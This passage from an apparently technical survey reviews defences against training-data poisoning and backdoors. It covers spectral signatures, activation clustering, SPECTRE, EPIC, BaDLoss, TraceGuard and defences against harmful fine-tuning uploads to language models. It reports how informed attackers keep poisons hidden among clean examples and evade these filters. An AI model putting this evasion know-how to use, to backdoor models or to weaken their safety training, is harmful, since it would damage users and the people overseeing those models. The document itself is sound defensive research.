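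A trusted set that lacks a rare group can do similar harm without an attacker. Suppose each common example has the gradient (1, 0) and each rare one (−0.2, 1). If all the trusted examples are common, a rare example's inner product with the average trusted gradient is −0.2, so its weight is zero. If one in ten trusted examples is rare, the inner product is −0.08 and the weight is still zero at first. The rare group gains weight only after the model has learned the common examples and their gradients have shrunk. If half the trusted examples are rare, the inner product is +0.42, and the rare group has positive weight from the start.

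Ren and colleagues guarantee that, with small enough steps, the loss on the trusted set never rises, but this is little help if that set is poisoned or incomplete. They could easily choose a balanced set of fours and nines because they knew which class was rare. A defender who doesn't know which groups exist can't balance the set in this way.

### Tests against deliberate attacks

Much of the evidence for reweighting comes from data with random label errors. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) analyses how learned weights change during training on such data. The few tests so far against deliberate attacks show that high loss can be a misleading sign of a malicious example.

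In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found that networks learn strong backdoors before they learn the clean images, so the poisons have unusually low losses early in training. Lowering the weight of high-loss examples would then favour the poisons. With weaker backdoors, the network learns the clean images first, as Shen and Sanghavi had found. One earlier defence treats the 5% of images with the lowest early losses as poisons. On CIFAR-10, with a simple visible trigger, it caught 95% of the poisons when they made up 5% of the training set, but only 2% of them when they made up 0.3%.

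Guo and colleagues instead weight each image by how close its internal features in the network are to those of trusted images of the same class. The closest 90% get a weight of 1, and the rest get less, down to −1. A negative weight trains the network to misclassify the example, which undoes some of what the network has learned if the example is a poisoned one. The weight becomes zero once the network misclassifies the example. Ren and colleagues had ruled out negative weights because they can make training unstable.

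Using the weights alone identified only 7% of the poisons from a backdoor designed to blend in, at a poison rate of 0.3%. Guo and colleagues therefore added a check that drops images whose labels don't match the nearest trusted class average. Together, the weights and the check kept the attack success rate below 2% and accuracy above 90% against three attacks on two image datasets, while each of eight earlier defences failed at least once. The attackers in these tests didn't know the defence.

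When Guo and colleagues cut the trusted set from ten images per class to one, recall stayed at 99%, but the false positive rate rose from 2% to 7% and accuracy fell from 92% to 87%. A false alarm does more harm here than in pruning, because the network may actively unlearn a genuine example.

Researchers have also tested learned weights in experiments that imitate a fine-tuning service, in which a company further trains a language model on a customer's data. An attacker can upload harmful examples to weaken the model's safety training. In *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the provider trains on the uploaded data together with trusted examples of safe answers to harmful requests. Uploaded examples that conflict with the trusted ones keep a high loss, and the method steadily lowers their weights. The paper reports a 74.4%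 improvement over earlier defences when 90% of the uploaded data were harmful. A filter that looked for rare points within such an upload would mostly flag the harmless examples, because the harmful ones are the majority.

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) uses two reference sets, one of safe examples and one of harmful examples. It weights the uploaded examples so that the data as a whole moves closer to the safe set and further from the harmful set, then trains on the examples with the largest weights.

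An attack can also affect weights that depend on the model being trained. *Antibody* (2026) gives an example a low weight if the model would probably refuse the request. If some harmful examples still influence the model, it becomes less likely to refuse, and the weights of the other harmful examples rise. *Antibody* tries to prevent this by simulating the shift beforehand and training the model to keep refusing after it.

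### Spreading suspicious data across several models

A majority vote among several models, as in the certificates described earlier, can also limit the influence of suspicious data. Those methods usually split the training set without considering which examples look suspicious. In *Robust ML model ensembles via risk-driven anti-clustering of training data*, Mauri, Apolloni and Damiani (2023) instead scored each example's risk by its distance from the boundaries between classes, and used the scores to split the data. They report that the resulting ensemble was more robust than a single model when 6% to 25% of the training set was poisoned.

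In *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (2025), Bena, Anisetti and colleagues compared two ways of using such scores. They flagged examples by their distance from the class boundary, their neighbours and the class centres. One version spread the risky examples evenly over all the models. The other sent the riskiest to a single model, which has only one vote. Khalifa University's *A Smarter Way to Protect Machine Learning from Tampered Data* (2025) presents keeping all the data as a practical advantage of both versions.

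The attacker relabelled some spam as legitimate, poisoning 2% to 11% of the training set. To measure each approach's best possible result, Bena and colleagues first told the defender which examples were poisons. On the Spambase emails, an undefended classifier caught 80.4% of spam on average. Spreading the poisons evenly across the models raised this to 81.6%, sending them all to one model raised it to 84.5%, and deleting them raised it to 87.4%.

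When the defender had to rely on the risk scores, sending the riskiest examples to one model improved on the undefended classifier by only 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points for splitting the data without regard to risk. The advantage was larger at poison rates of 6% or more, where sending the riskiest examples to one model gained 4.7 points. But when the defender isolated every example with at least one of the three flags, the share of spam caught fell by about 47 points, probably because the other models lost too much useful data.

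On Musk2, a smaller dataset of molecules, both versions did worse than no defence, even when the defender knew which examples were poisons. They detected 72.2% of the target class, compared with 79.3% for a single undefended model. The poisons were concentrated in a few regions of the data, so isolating them left the other models with few examples from those regions.

Bena and colleagues also chose different risk-score thresholds depending on the attack, which a real defender could do only by guessing the attack correctly. Their attacker did not know about the defence. An attacker who did could choose poisons with low risk scores, which would then reach all the models.

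## Finding backdoored examples in a network's internal representations

Guo and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, judged images by the features a network computes from them rather than by their pixels. Several older backdoor filters do the same. An image with a trigger can look almost the same as a clean one, but a network that has learned the backdoor has to respond to it differently. The difference can show up in the network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next.

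### Ordinary pixels, unusual activations

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. An attacker might change one pixel in some photographs of planes and label them "bird". Genuine photographs of birds differ from one another in most of their 3,072 numbers, so neither the changed pixel nor the plane makes a poisoned photograph stand out.

To fit the wrong label, however, the network must give one pixel more weight than all the evidence that the picture shows a plane. Its later layers therefore amplify the pixel's effect, which pushes the poisons' activations in roughly the same direction. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) give a second possible reason in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. The network may learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to birds, so training doesn't push it to represent poisoned planes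 and real birds alike.

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) compared 5,000 clean images with 500 poisoned ones in the same class. They could not separate the two groups using pixels. In a late layer of the network, the lengths of the groups' activation vectors overlapped, but the groups were clearly separated along the direction in which the activations varied most.

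### The spectral signatures procedure

Tran and colleagues turned this into a filter:

1. Train a network on the whole training set, including any poisons.
2. Take one class, pass its examples through the network, and record each example's activations rᵢ in a late layer.
3. Subtract the class average r̄ from each.
4. Find the direction v in which the centred activations vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has the centred activations as its rows.
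5. Give each example the suspicion score ⟨rᵢ − r̄, v⟩².
6. If the class may contain up to m poisons, delete the 1.5m examples with the highest scores.
7. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining examples.

The method scores examples as Sever does, but uses activations instead of gradients. Tran and colleagues report that Sever and related methods did not reliably detect these backdoors.

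They also proved when the filter works. Suppose poisons make up a share ε of the class, and neither the clean activations nor the poisoned ones have a standard deviation above σ in any direction. The filter can separate nearly all the poisons from nearly all the clean examples if the distance D between the two groups' averages satisfies

D² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The poisons add ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between the averages. At the required distance this is almost 6σ², far more than the clean data contribute in any direction, so v must point mostly along that line. With ε = 5%, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart, and with ε = 1%, about 24. The constant 6 could be made smaller, but the formula shows why a few poisons are harder to find than many.

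In the CIFAR-10 tests, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. Before filtering, the attack success rate was between 74% and 99.9%. After filtering and retraining, it was within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained without poisoned images, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92–93%. In most tests the filter missed fewer than ten poisoned images. In the worst case it missed 57 of 250, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%.

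With m = 250, the procedure removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of these are clean. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images in every class, so enough remain for training.

The filter might fail on a class with natural subgroups, because the direction of greatest variation could separate the subgroups rather than the poisoned examples. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and adding poisoned pictures of cars. The filter still removed every poisoned picture. However, cats and dogs are equally common in that class, so the result is weak evidence about how the filter would treat a small genuine subgroup.

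### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, split each class's activations into two clusters instead of ranking them along one direction. They took the activations from the last hidden layer, reduced them to ten numbers per example, and applied a standard clustering algorithm.

The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether one of them consists of poisons. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

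- Relative size. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70/30, while a poisoned class split roughly into its clean and poisoned parts.
- Fit. A standard measure of how well two clusters describe the data was usually higher for poisoned classes, but the ranges overlapped.
- Retraining. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. If it mostly agrees with their labels, they are probably genuine. If it mostly assigns them to one other class, they are probably poisons from that class.

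Retraining worked best and also offers some protection to unusual genuine examples, but a network may misclassify a rare subgroup because the defender left it out of training. When Chen and colleagues left out a clean cluster of handwritten fives, the new network labelled only 57% of them correctly.

Clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of MNIST examples correctly when poisons made up 10% of each class, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Clustering the activations also made no errors on traffic signs, or on film reviews that used a made-up signature as the trigger. Poisons made up 10% to 33% of the affected classes in these tests, so the algorithm had a sizeable second cluster to find.

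Chen and colleagues also repaired a poisoned MNIST network by giving the detected poisons their correct labels and continuing training. The test error for each digit, measured on clean and triggered images together, fell from about a third to at most 1.6%. This took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, whereas retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

### SPECTRE and uneven variation

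Spectral signatures can fail when clean activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the clean variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of the class are poisons, shifted by 10 in the second direction. The poisons raise the variance there from 1 to about 5.8. The first direction still has the greatest variance, and the poisons look normal along it.

SPECTRE, a filter from 2021, corrects for this. As Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, it first uses robust statistics to estimate the mean and covariance of the clean data. It then whitens the activations, using these estimates to rescale them so that clean data would vary equally in every direction, and looks for the direction of greatest variation. In the example, the variances become 1 and 5.8, so the poisons'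 direction stands out.

The defender needs the robust estimate because whitening the data with the covariance of all the examples, including the poisons, would make the variance 1 in both directions, and the poisons would no longer stand out. The filters in earlier sections failed in much the same way when they estimated what is normal from poisoned data.

### Poisons that stay among the clean examples

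All three filters depend on what Qi and colleagues call the latent separability assumption, that a network trained on poisoned data will represent poisons and clean examples of the same class as separate groups. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gave early evidence that this assumption can fail. It tested spectral signatures against poisons with no visible trigger and plausible labels. Although the filter searched only the poisoned class and flagged 135 images, it found none of the 100 poisons for most pairs of classes.

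Qi and colleagues then designed two attacks to avoid separation without any control over the training process. They tested these and six earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, with 150 poisoned examples whose labels were changed, or 0.3% of the training set. SCAn, the fourth filter in the table, also looks for two groups within a class.

| Filter | Recall, six earlier attacks | Recall, two informed attacks | Attack success after filtering, informed attacks |
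|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 77% and 98% |
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% and 10% | 62% and 93% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% and 0% | 76% and 98% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% and 0% | 78% and 98% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% and 0% | 69% and 95% |

SPECTRE had looked almost perfect against the earlier attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.2%, but it removed almost nothing when attackers knew what such filters look for.

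These results also show that recall, the share of poisons removed, can be a poor guide to whether a defence stops an attack. Spectral signatures removed about 63% of the poisons in two of the earlier attacks, but after retraining, one attack succeeded 1% of the time and the other 96%.

In one of the attacks, hiding the poisons better weakened the backdoor. At the strongest setting, its success rate fell from 89% to 57% even without a filter. Concealment also got worse as the number of poisons approached 1,000. Qi and colleagues still found some difference between poisons and clean examples when they used their knowledge of which were which to draw the best dividing line. A defender doesn't have that knowledge.

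Filters can also perform very differently on attacks that don't try to evade them. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, tested several on CIFAR-10 with a different network and higher poison rates. With mislabelled poisons at 1.5%, the network classified only 20% of triggered images correctly without filtering. SPECTRE left this accuracy unchanged, while spectral signatures raised it to 31%. With correctly labelled poisons at 5%, spectral signatures raised it from 42% to 86%, almost the network's ordinary accuracy, but SPECTRE raised it only to 51%. SPECTRE did better than spectral signatures in Qi and colleagues' tests, so neither study is enough to show which filter is better in general.

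### Dropping isolated gradients during training

The filters above train a network, clean the data once and then retrain from scratch. EPIC instead removes examples during training. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, designed it mainly for targeted attacks that use slightly altered images with plausible labels.

A filter doesn't need to find every poison to stop an attack. In one attack on a network trained from scratch, only 8% of the 500 poisons were effective, meaning that the attack worked with them alone and failed without them. When a network already had fixed features and only its last layer was being trained, about 90% were effective.

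The effective poisons did not have the highest losses. Filtering by loss mainly removed clean images. But their gradients moved away from those of their own class early in training, each along a different path, and so became isolated. EPIC looks for this isolation:

1. Train normally for a few rounds.
2. In each class, choose a set of medoids, which are real examples chosen so that every example's gradient is as close as possible to that of some medoid.
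3. Assign each example to its nearest medoid.
4. Delete every medoid that has no example assigned to it except itself.
5. Continue training, and repeat the search every few rounds.

For example, suppose the gradients are single numbers: 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 5.0, 5.1 and 9.0. The best three medoids are 1.1, 9.0 and either 5.0 or 5.1. Only 9.0 is alone in its cluster, so EPIC deletes it. With two medoids, 9.0 would share a medoid with 5.0 and 5.1, so EPIC would keep it. With four, at least one of the ordinary values would also be alone, and EPIC would delete it too.

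The number of medoids had the same effect in real tests. The table gives results for a strong targeted attack on CIFAR-10 with a 1% poison rate, after 200 passes through the data.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 95.0% | 1 h 18 min |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 93.0% | 3 h 22 min |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.9% | 2 h 33 min |
| Limited gradients with noise (Hong and colleagues) | 2% | 80.7% | 1 h 23 min |
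| EPIC, medoids 10% of data | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1 h 50 min |
| EPIC, medoids 20% of data | 1.0% | 89.7% | 1 h 35 min |
| EPIC, medoids 30% of data | 0.7% | 87.1% | 1 h 28 min |

The smallest setting gives most of the protection and lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. Tripling the number of medoids lowers accuracy by more than 5 further points, with little benefit. Against a backdoor attack, EPIC reduced the success rate from 79% to 12%, a weaker result than against the targeted attacks. When only the last layer was trained, it reduced the success rate of another targeted attack from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy.

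Yang and colleagues proved that training with EPIC stays close to training on all the data if the deletions change the overall gradient only slightly. The proof concerns the model's usefulness and doesn't guarantee that the effective poisons are gone. They assumed that the attacker may know the defence but did not test an attack designed against it. To evade EPIC, an attacker would need effective poisons with similar gradients. Yang and colleagues expected these to take a great deal of computation to make, though they left one possible approach to future work. Koh and colleagues' grouped poisons defeated filters that searched for isolated points, which is a reason for caution about EPIC.

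### Several backdoors at once

A large dataset collected from the web may contain poisons from several attackers. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, put seven kinds of poison into CIFAR-10 and six into GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Poisons made up about 8% of the CIFAR-10 data and 10% of the GTSRB data. The networks learned all the backdoors at once and lost little accuracy on ordinary images. One backdoor failed completely when it was the only one in GTSRB, but worked more than 90% of the time alongside the others.

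Six existing defences did badly in this setting. One kept the attack success rate low on CIFAR-10, but only by deleting so much data that the network did no better than guessing. Of the rest, spectral signatures did best on that dataset, but three of the seven attacks still succeeded against it almost every time.

Part of the difficulty is that, as Guo and colleagues also found, networks learn some backdoors faster than clean images and others more slowly, so neither a high loss nor a low one is a reliable sign of poison. Alex and colleagues' defence, BaDLoss, compares the whole course of each example's loss with that of examples known to be clean:

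1. Add 250 trusted examples to the training set.
2. Train a network for 30 passes through the data, recording every example's loss after each pass.
3. Treat each example's list of losses as a point, and measure its average distance from the 50 nearest trusted examples.
4. Delete the 40% of examples with the largest distances, then train a new network on the rest.

Suppose a typical trusted example has losses of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 in three passes. A quickly learned poison with losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.0 is at a distance of 1.8 from it, and a slowly learned one with losses of 2.5, 2.3 and 1.9 is at a distance of 2.0. A clean example with losses of 2.1, 1.2 and 0.5 is at a distance of only 0.2.

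With all the attacks present, BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate to 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on the traffic signs, compared with averages of 64.5% and 84.3% for the other defences. Alex and colleagues chose the settings on CIFAR-10 and used them unchanged on the traffic signs, which makes the second result more convincing. But none of the attackers tried to imitate the loss pattern of clean examples.

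BaDLoss also deletes many clean images. On CIFAR-10, about 8% of the images were poisoned and it deleted 40%, so at least four-fifths of the deleted images were clean. The reported loss of accuracy was small, but it is an average, and accuracy on minority classes may have fallen more.

### Security data and recent comparisons

Many security products classify files or network traffic with ensembles of decision trees, which have no internal activations to inspect. Severi and colleagues note that earlier attempts to run spectral signatures and similar filters directly on malware features did not work. Trusted examples are also expensive in this field because experts have to check each one.

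Severi and colleagues instead used what they knew about the attacker's constraints. Attackers in this field can seldom choose the labels, so the poisons must be among the examples labelled harmless. A trigger must also involve features that matter to the classifier, or it will have no effect. The defence therefore uses only the most important features to group the examples by density, then scores the groups over several rounds to isolate the suspicious ones. In tests on network traffic and malware with several types of classifier, it cut attack success by up to 90% at poison rates of up to 5%.

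*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested six defences, including spectral signatures, the sphere and slab rules and a loss filter, against a newer attack on malware detectors. The general filters deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class and reduced attack success in a few cases, but it remained high for most combinations of detector and defence. The poisons were valid Windows programs whose features closely resembled those of normal training examples.

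Image benchmarks may also make defences look better than they are. *SoK* (2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that researchers had tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about a fifth of the papers used the harder ImageNet-1K. *RPP* (2026) adds that existing defences implicitly assume classes of similar size, which real datasets rarely have. It proposes a detector with a certificate that also covers classes of unequal size.

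The older filters are still used as points of comparison. *SCR* (2026) compares a new detector with eight others, including SPECTRE, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code. *SCR* counts a detector as failed if its recall is below 80%. This threshold makes detectors easy to compare, but in Qi and colleagues' tests a recall of 63% was enough to stop one backdoor and useless against another.

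### A backdoor or a natural feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no filter can detect backdoors in general, because a trigger may be indistinguishable from a natural feature. They added hats to some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels as "cat". The trained network tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats. Every label was correct, and someone with no intention of attacking the network could have taken similar photos.

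An attacker may not need to change the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". If the same training set could arise with or without an attacker, a filter that uses only the data must treat both cases alike. Kearns and Li's argument about malicious noise has a similar structure, though Khaddaj and colleagues support theirs with examples rather than a formal impossibility proof.

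They conclude that every defence relies on some assumption about the data or the attack, and that each assumption suggests a way for the defence to fail:

- Filters on activations need poisons to separate from clean examples. Qi and colleagues' attacks avoid this.
- Some defences expect a trigger to be small or simple. A hat is neither.
- Others expect that training on poisons won't improve accuracy on clean data. Poisons with correct labels can improve it.
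- Certificates based on voting work well only if a model can manage without features that appear in very few examples. Real models often need such features.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when k of its training examples have that feature, where a higher output means greater confidence in the given label. The feature's strength is the gain from one more example:

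s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A backdoor has to be strong for at least some k, since the output is low without poisoned examples and high with all of them. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the backdoor instead.

The formal result requires the trigger to be stronger, by some margin, than every other feature that appears in the same number of examples. It also requires that a linear formula can predict how the model's output changes when training examples are included or left out, with an error that is small enough relative to that margin. The poisoned examples are then the group that most increases the model's output on one another, relative to the effect of the other examples.

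Finding that group exactly is computationally hard, and the defender would need to know its size. Khaddaj and colleagues used an approximate search and trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 to estimate the effects. After they deleted the examples with the highest scores, usually 10% of the data, accuracy on triggered images was within 1 percentage point of ordinary accuracy for all eight attacks. Ordinary accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

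In one test, the assumption failed at first because there were too many poisoned images. Half of them were enough to teach the backdoor completely, so adding another made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% fixed this, but Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned.

Rare genuine examples can contain strong features too. Khaddaj and colleagues mention that adding one picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed. In a dataset with no poisoned examples, their filter might therefore remove the pictures of that breed.

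### Filtering and robust learning

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies when a backdoor is possible. It considers a two-class problem where some available classifier makes no errors on clean data and training finds the classifier with the fewest errors. The attacker adds a trigger that doesn't change an example's true class and gives the example the wrong label.

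A problem's memorisation capacity is the number of separate regions, outside the clean data, where a classifier can give any answers and still be correct on clean data. For example, if a word never occurs in clean email, a linear spam filter can give it any weight without affecting clean messages. More generally, if examples have d features but clean data vary in only s directions, the capacity for a linear classifier is at least d − s when the attacker may shift examples in any direction.

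Manoj and Blum proved that this kind of backdoor attack is possible if and only if the attacker's triggers can reach at least one such region. The number of poisons required doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so they can be a tiny share of a very large dataset. This makes them harder to find with spectral signatures.

A second set of results assumes the defender knows every alteration the attacker might use as a trigger. The defender can then try to train a classifier to give the right answer under all of them, a form of adversarial training. This is possible on clean data. On poisoned data, the classifier must still label planes with the trigger as "planes", but they are labelled "birds" in the poisoned examples. If there are enough of these examples, the training loss stays high, so the defender can detect the poisoning. In a small test on MNIST, this loss rose with the share of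 poisoned examples.

Manoj and Blum also showed that filtering and robust learning are nearly equivalent in this setting:

- Suppose poisons are at most a third of the training set. If a filter keeps nearly all the clean examples and leaves a set on which adversarial training reaches a low loss, the resulting classifier will resist the triggers on new data too.
- Suppose poisons are at most a sixth of the training set. If some method can learn a resistant classifier even with twice that share of poisons, a defender can use it to build a successful filter. Intuitively, such a classifier gives a poison its true class, which contradicts the poison's label.

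Both results require enough clean data and a limit on the complexity of the classifiers. They show that the defender can't avoid the filtering problem by choosing a better training method, since any method that worked would also provide a filter. They don't provide an efficient filter for neural networks, because the adversarial training step may be too hard to compute.

The equivalence is compatible with Khaddaj and colleagues' argument because it assumes that the defender already knows the possible triggers and that the poisons have wrong labels. The first assumption fails if the defender hasn't thought of hats, and the second fails if cats in hats are labelled "cat".

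## Filtering image-text data without knowing the poison rate

Most of the filters described so far leave the defender to decide how much data to delete, which is hard without knowing how many examples are poisoned, if any.

Deleting a generous share of the training data can discard many clean examples. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack that changes only the labels of 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. In one test, SPECTRE cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 1.0% by deleting 20% of every class, or 10,000 images, of which about 8,600 were clean. Another filter cut the rate to 0.2% by deleting 2,981 images. It compared each image with the class averages, using features from a network that had not been trained on the suspect labels.

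Image-text data adds a further difficulty because each poisoned pair can look plausible. CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, learns to represent an image and its caption as similar lists of numbers. Other vision-language models learn to write text about an image. An attacker can teach either kind to associate pictures of one thing with text about another. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that runs before training and sets its own threshold for removing pairs.

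### Poisons have to pull together

Like Sever, TraceGuard relies on the fact that poisons have to push a model in roughly the same direction to change what it learns. Sever looks for that direction in the gradients of a trained model, while TraceGuard looks for traces of it in the data.

Li and colleagues write the increase in the behaviour the attacker wants as

ΔJ = R + ε · [I(z₁) + … + I(zₘ)]

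Here ε is the poison rate (as a share of the whole training set), and each z is a pattern that several poisons share, such as a trigger or a repeated phrase. I(z) is the share of poisons with that pattern multiplied by their average effect, and R is whatever this approximation leaves out. If the attack needs an increase of at least κ, and R is smaller than κ, then at least one pattern must satisfy

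I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|) / (εm)

The fewer poisoned examples there are, the more strongly each one with that pattern has to influence training. This doesn't prove that the stronger influence leaves visible traces in the images and captions. Li and colleagues treat that as a prediction to test.

TraceGuard was tested on weak, medium and strong versions of five attacks, with the number of poisons held fixed. As the attacks got stronger, the poisons moved further from the clean data on TraceGuard's measurements. The similarity between each image and its caption was much less useful. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught at most 13% of the poisons in any of the strong attacks. No single measurement worked well on every attack. One caught 90% of the poisons in an attack called Shadowcast, but the best measurement for another, BadCLIP, caught only 28%.

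### Six measurements

TraceGuard uses a ready-made copy of CLIP to turn every image and text into a list of numbers, then finds each example's ten nearest neighbours by image and by text. The first measurement asks whether examples with similar images also have similar text:

S(i) = (1/k) · Σ ⟨tᵢ, tⱼ⟩, summed over the k examples whose images are closest to image i

Each t is the list of numbers that represents a text, scaled so that identical texts have a similarity of 1. Suppose k = 3 and the caption of an ordinary dog photograph has similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 to the captions of the three nearest images. Its support is 0.8. If another dog photograph has a caption about a boat, the similarities might be 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, which gives a support of 0.2.

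The six measurements are:

- Image-to-text support is the quantity just calculated. A low value is suspicious.
- Text-to-image support starts from the nearest texts and averages the similarity of their images.
- Neighbour disagreement follows image neighbours and then text neighbours, and checks whether the opposite order leads to the same examples.
- The support gap is the drop in similarity between image and text for the same neighbours. If the boat-captioned photograph has an average image similarity of 0.9 to its neighbours, the gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. TraceGuard also computes the gap starting from the text, and keeps the larger value.
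- Phrase frequency is the share of the corpus that contains the example's most common short phrase.
- Erasure gain is the largest rise in image-to-text support from deleting one phrase. If deleting a phrase raises the support from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is 0.4.

Harmless data can produce any of these signs. Captions often repeat stock phrases, and unusual photographs may have unusual neighbours.

### From rankings to a cut

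The six measurements have different scales, so TraceGuard converts each into a ranking. Averaging all six could hide an attack that shows up in only one or two, so TraceGuard produces five rankings from them instead. The first combines the two support measurements, and the second uses neighbour disagreement alone. The third combines erasure gain with phrase frequency, and the fourth combines it with the support gap. The fifth ranks each example by its most suspicious position in any of the six original rankings.

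Each example then gets an agreement count from 0 to 5, the number of rankings that place it in their top 10%. TraceGuard starts from the ranking whose top examples agree best with the others, and considers cutting off the top 1%, 2%, 5% and so on up to 70%. For each share p, the contrast c is the average agreement count above the cut minus the average below it. Among shares with a contrast of at least 1, TraceGuard picks the one with the largest value of p · (c − 2). Suppose four of the shares give these results:

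| Share cut off (p) | Contrast (c) | p · (c − 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 | 0.015 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 0.060 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 0.040 |
| 20% | 1.6 | −0.080 |

TraceGuard would select the 5% cut. The 1% cut has a higher contrast but covers fewer suspicious examples, while the larger cuts include too many examples that few rankings flag.

This first selection can be poor, so TraceGuard tries to improve it. It looks for phrases that are common among the selected examples but rare in the whole corpus, and forms an alternative set from every example that contains them. If the pattern isn't in the text, it looks for a small group of examples at the top of a ranking with raw values far more extreme than those just below. It deletes the alternative set with the highest contrast, or the first selection if no alternative qualifies. On the MP-Nav attack, this step raised recall from 5% to 100% and lowered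 the false positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

### Results on 19 attacks

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 attack configurations, using the same settings for all of them. Eight targeted image-text training or retrieval, nine targeted models that generate text, and two came from research on image-only models. Mean recall was 98.4%, and the mean false positive rate was 5.4%. Recall was at least 90% on every attack, while the false positive rate ranged from 0% to 16.2%. The competing filter with the highest recall, which uses a vision-language model to check whether image and text are consistent, averaged 46.9% recall and a 23.0% false positive rate.

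After training on the filtered data, the remaining attack effect, usually measured by success rate, was at most 1% in 13 configurations and at most 10% in 17. The two clear failures were TokenSwap, at 39.2%, and ToxicTextCLIP, at 94.0%. TraceGuard had removed 91% of ToxicTextCLIP's poisons, but the attack was slightly more successful than without a filter. The poisons that TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain the attack. In a separate run, deleting every poison cut the success rate from 81.2% to 1.6%, while deleting only the poisons that TraceGuard had found left it at 79.0%.

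Performance on ordinary tasks fell by 18.8 percentage points for Shadowcast and 14.2 for MP-Nav. It fell about as much when the researchers deleted only poisoned examples, so the loss of clean data does not seem to explain the drop. The model had apparently also been learning something useful for its ordinary task from the poisoned examples.

### Deleting the same number of other examples

Deleting a random 5% of the data removes about 5% of the poisons, and the loss of data may affect how well the model learns anything, including the attack. A fall in attack success after filtering therefore doesn't show that the filter chose the right examples. To test whether TraceGuard did, Li and colleagues compared it with two other ways of deleting the same number of examples. The table gives average attack success rates over three training runs.

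| Examples deleted | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.7% |
| Same number, at random | 28.4% | 57.5% | 88.8% |
| Same number, by ordinary similarity and density | 26.8% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| TraceGuard's selection | 1.6% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| All poisons and nothing else | 1.3% | 0.1% | 5.6% |

TraceGuard did about as well as deletion with perfect knowledge of the poisons, and the other deletions achieved little. The results of random deletion varied widely between runs for Text-Guided Backdoor, but the other two columns leave little doubt that it matters which examples are deleted.

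Fixing the number of deletions also makes it fairer to compare filters. Dey and Islam had several filters each delete 2,728 images in a test where the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding wrong labels, ranked poisons above clean images 95.9% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the researchers' own filter. But after retraining, the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the researchers' filter. The ranking percentages cover the whole dataset, but each filter deletes only the images at the top of its ranking.

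### Attackers who know TraceGuard

If the premise is right, hiding the shared pattern should also weaken the attack. Li and colleagues tested this with informed attackers who varied the wording of the poisons, altered their images or did both.

The results for BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav mostly fit the premise. Varying the wording left recall at 100%, and the attacks succeeded at most 9.0% of the time after filtering. Changing both images and wording could reduce recall on BadCLIP++ to 1%, but the attack then succeeded about 8% of the time without any filter, down from 87.4%.

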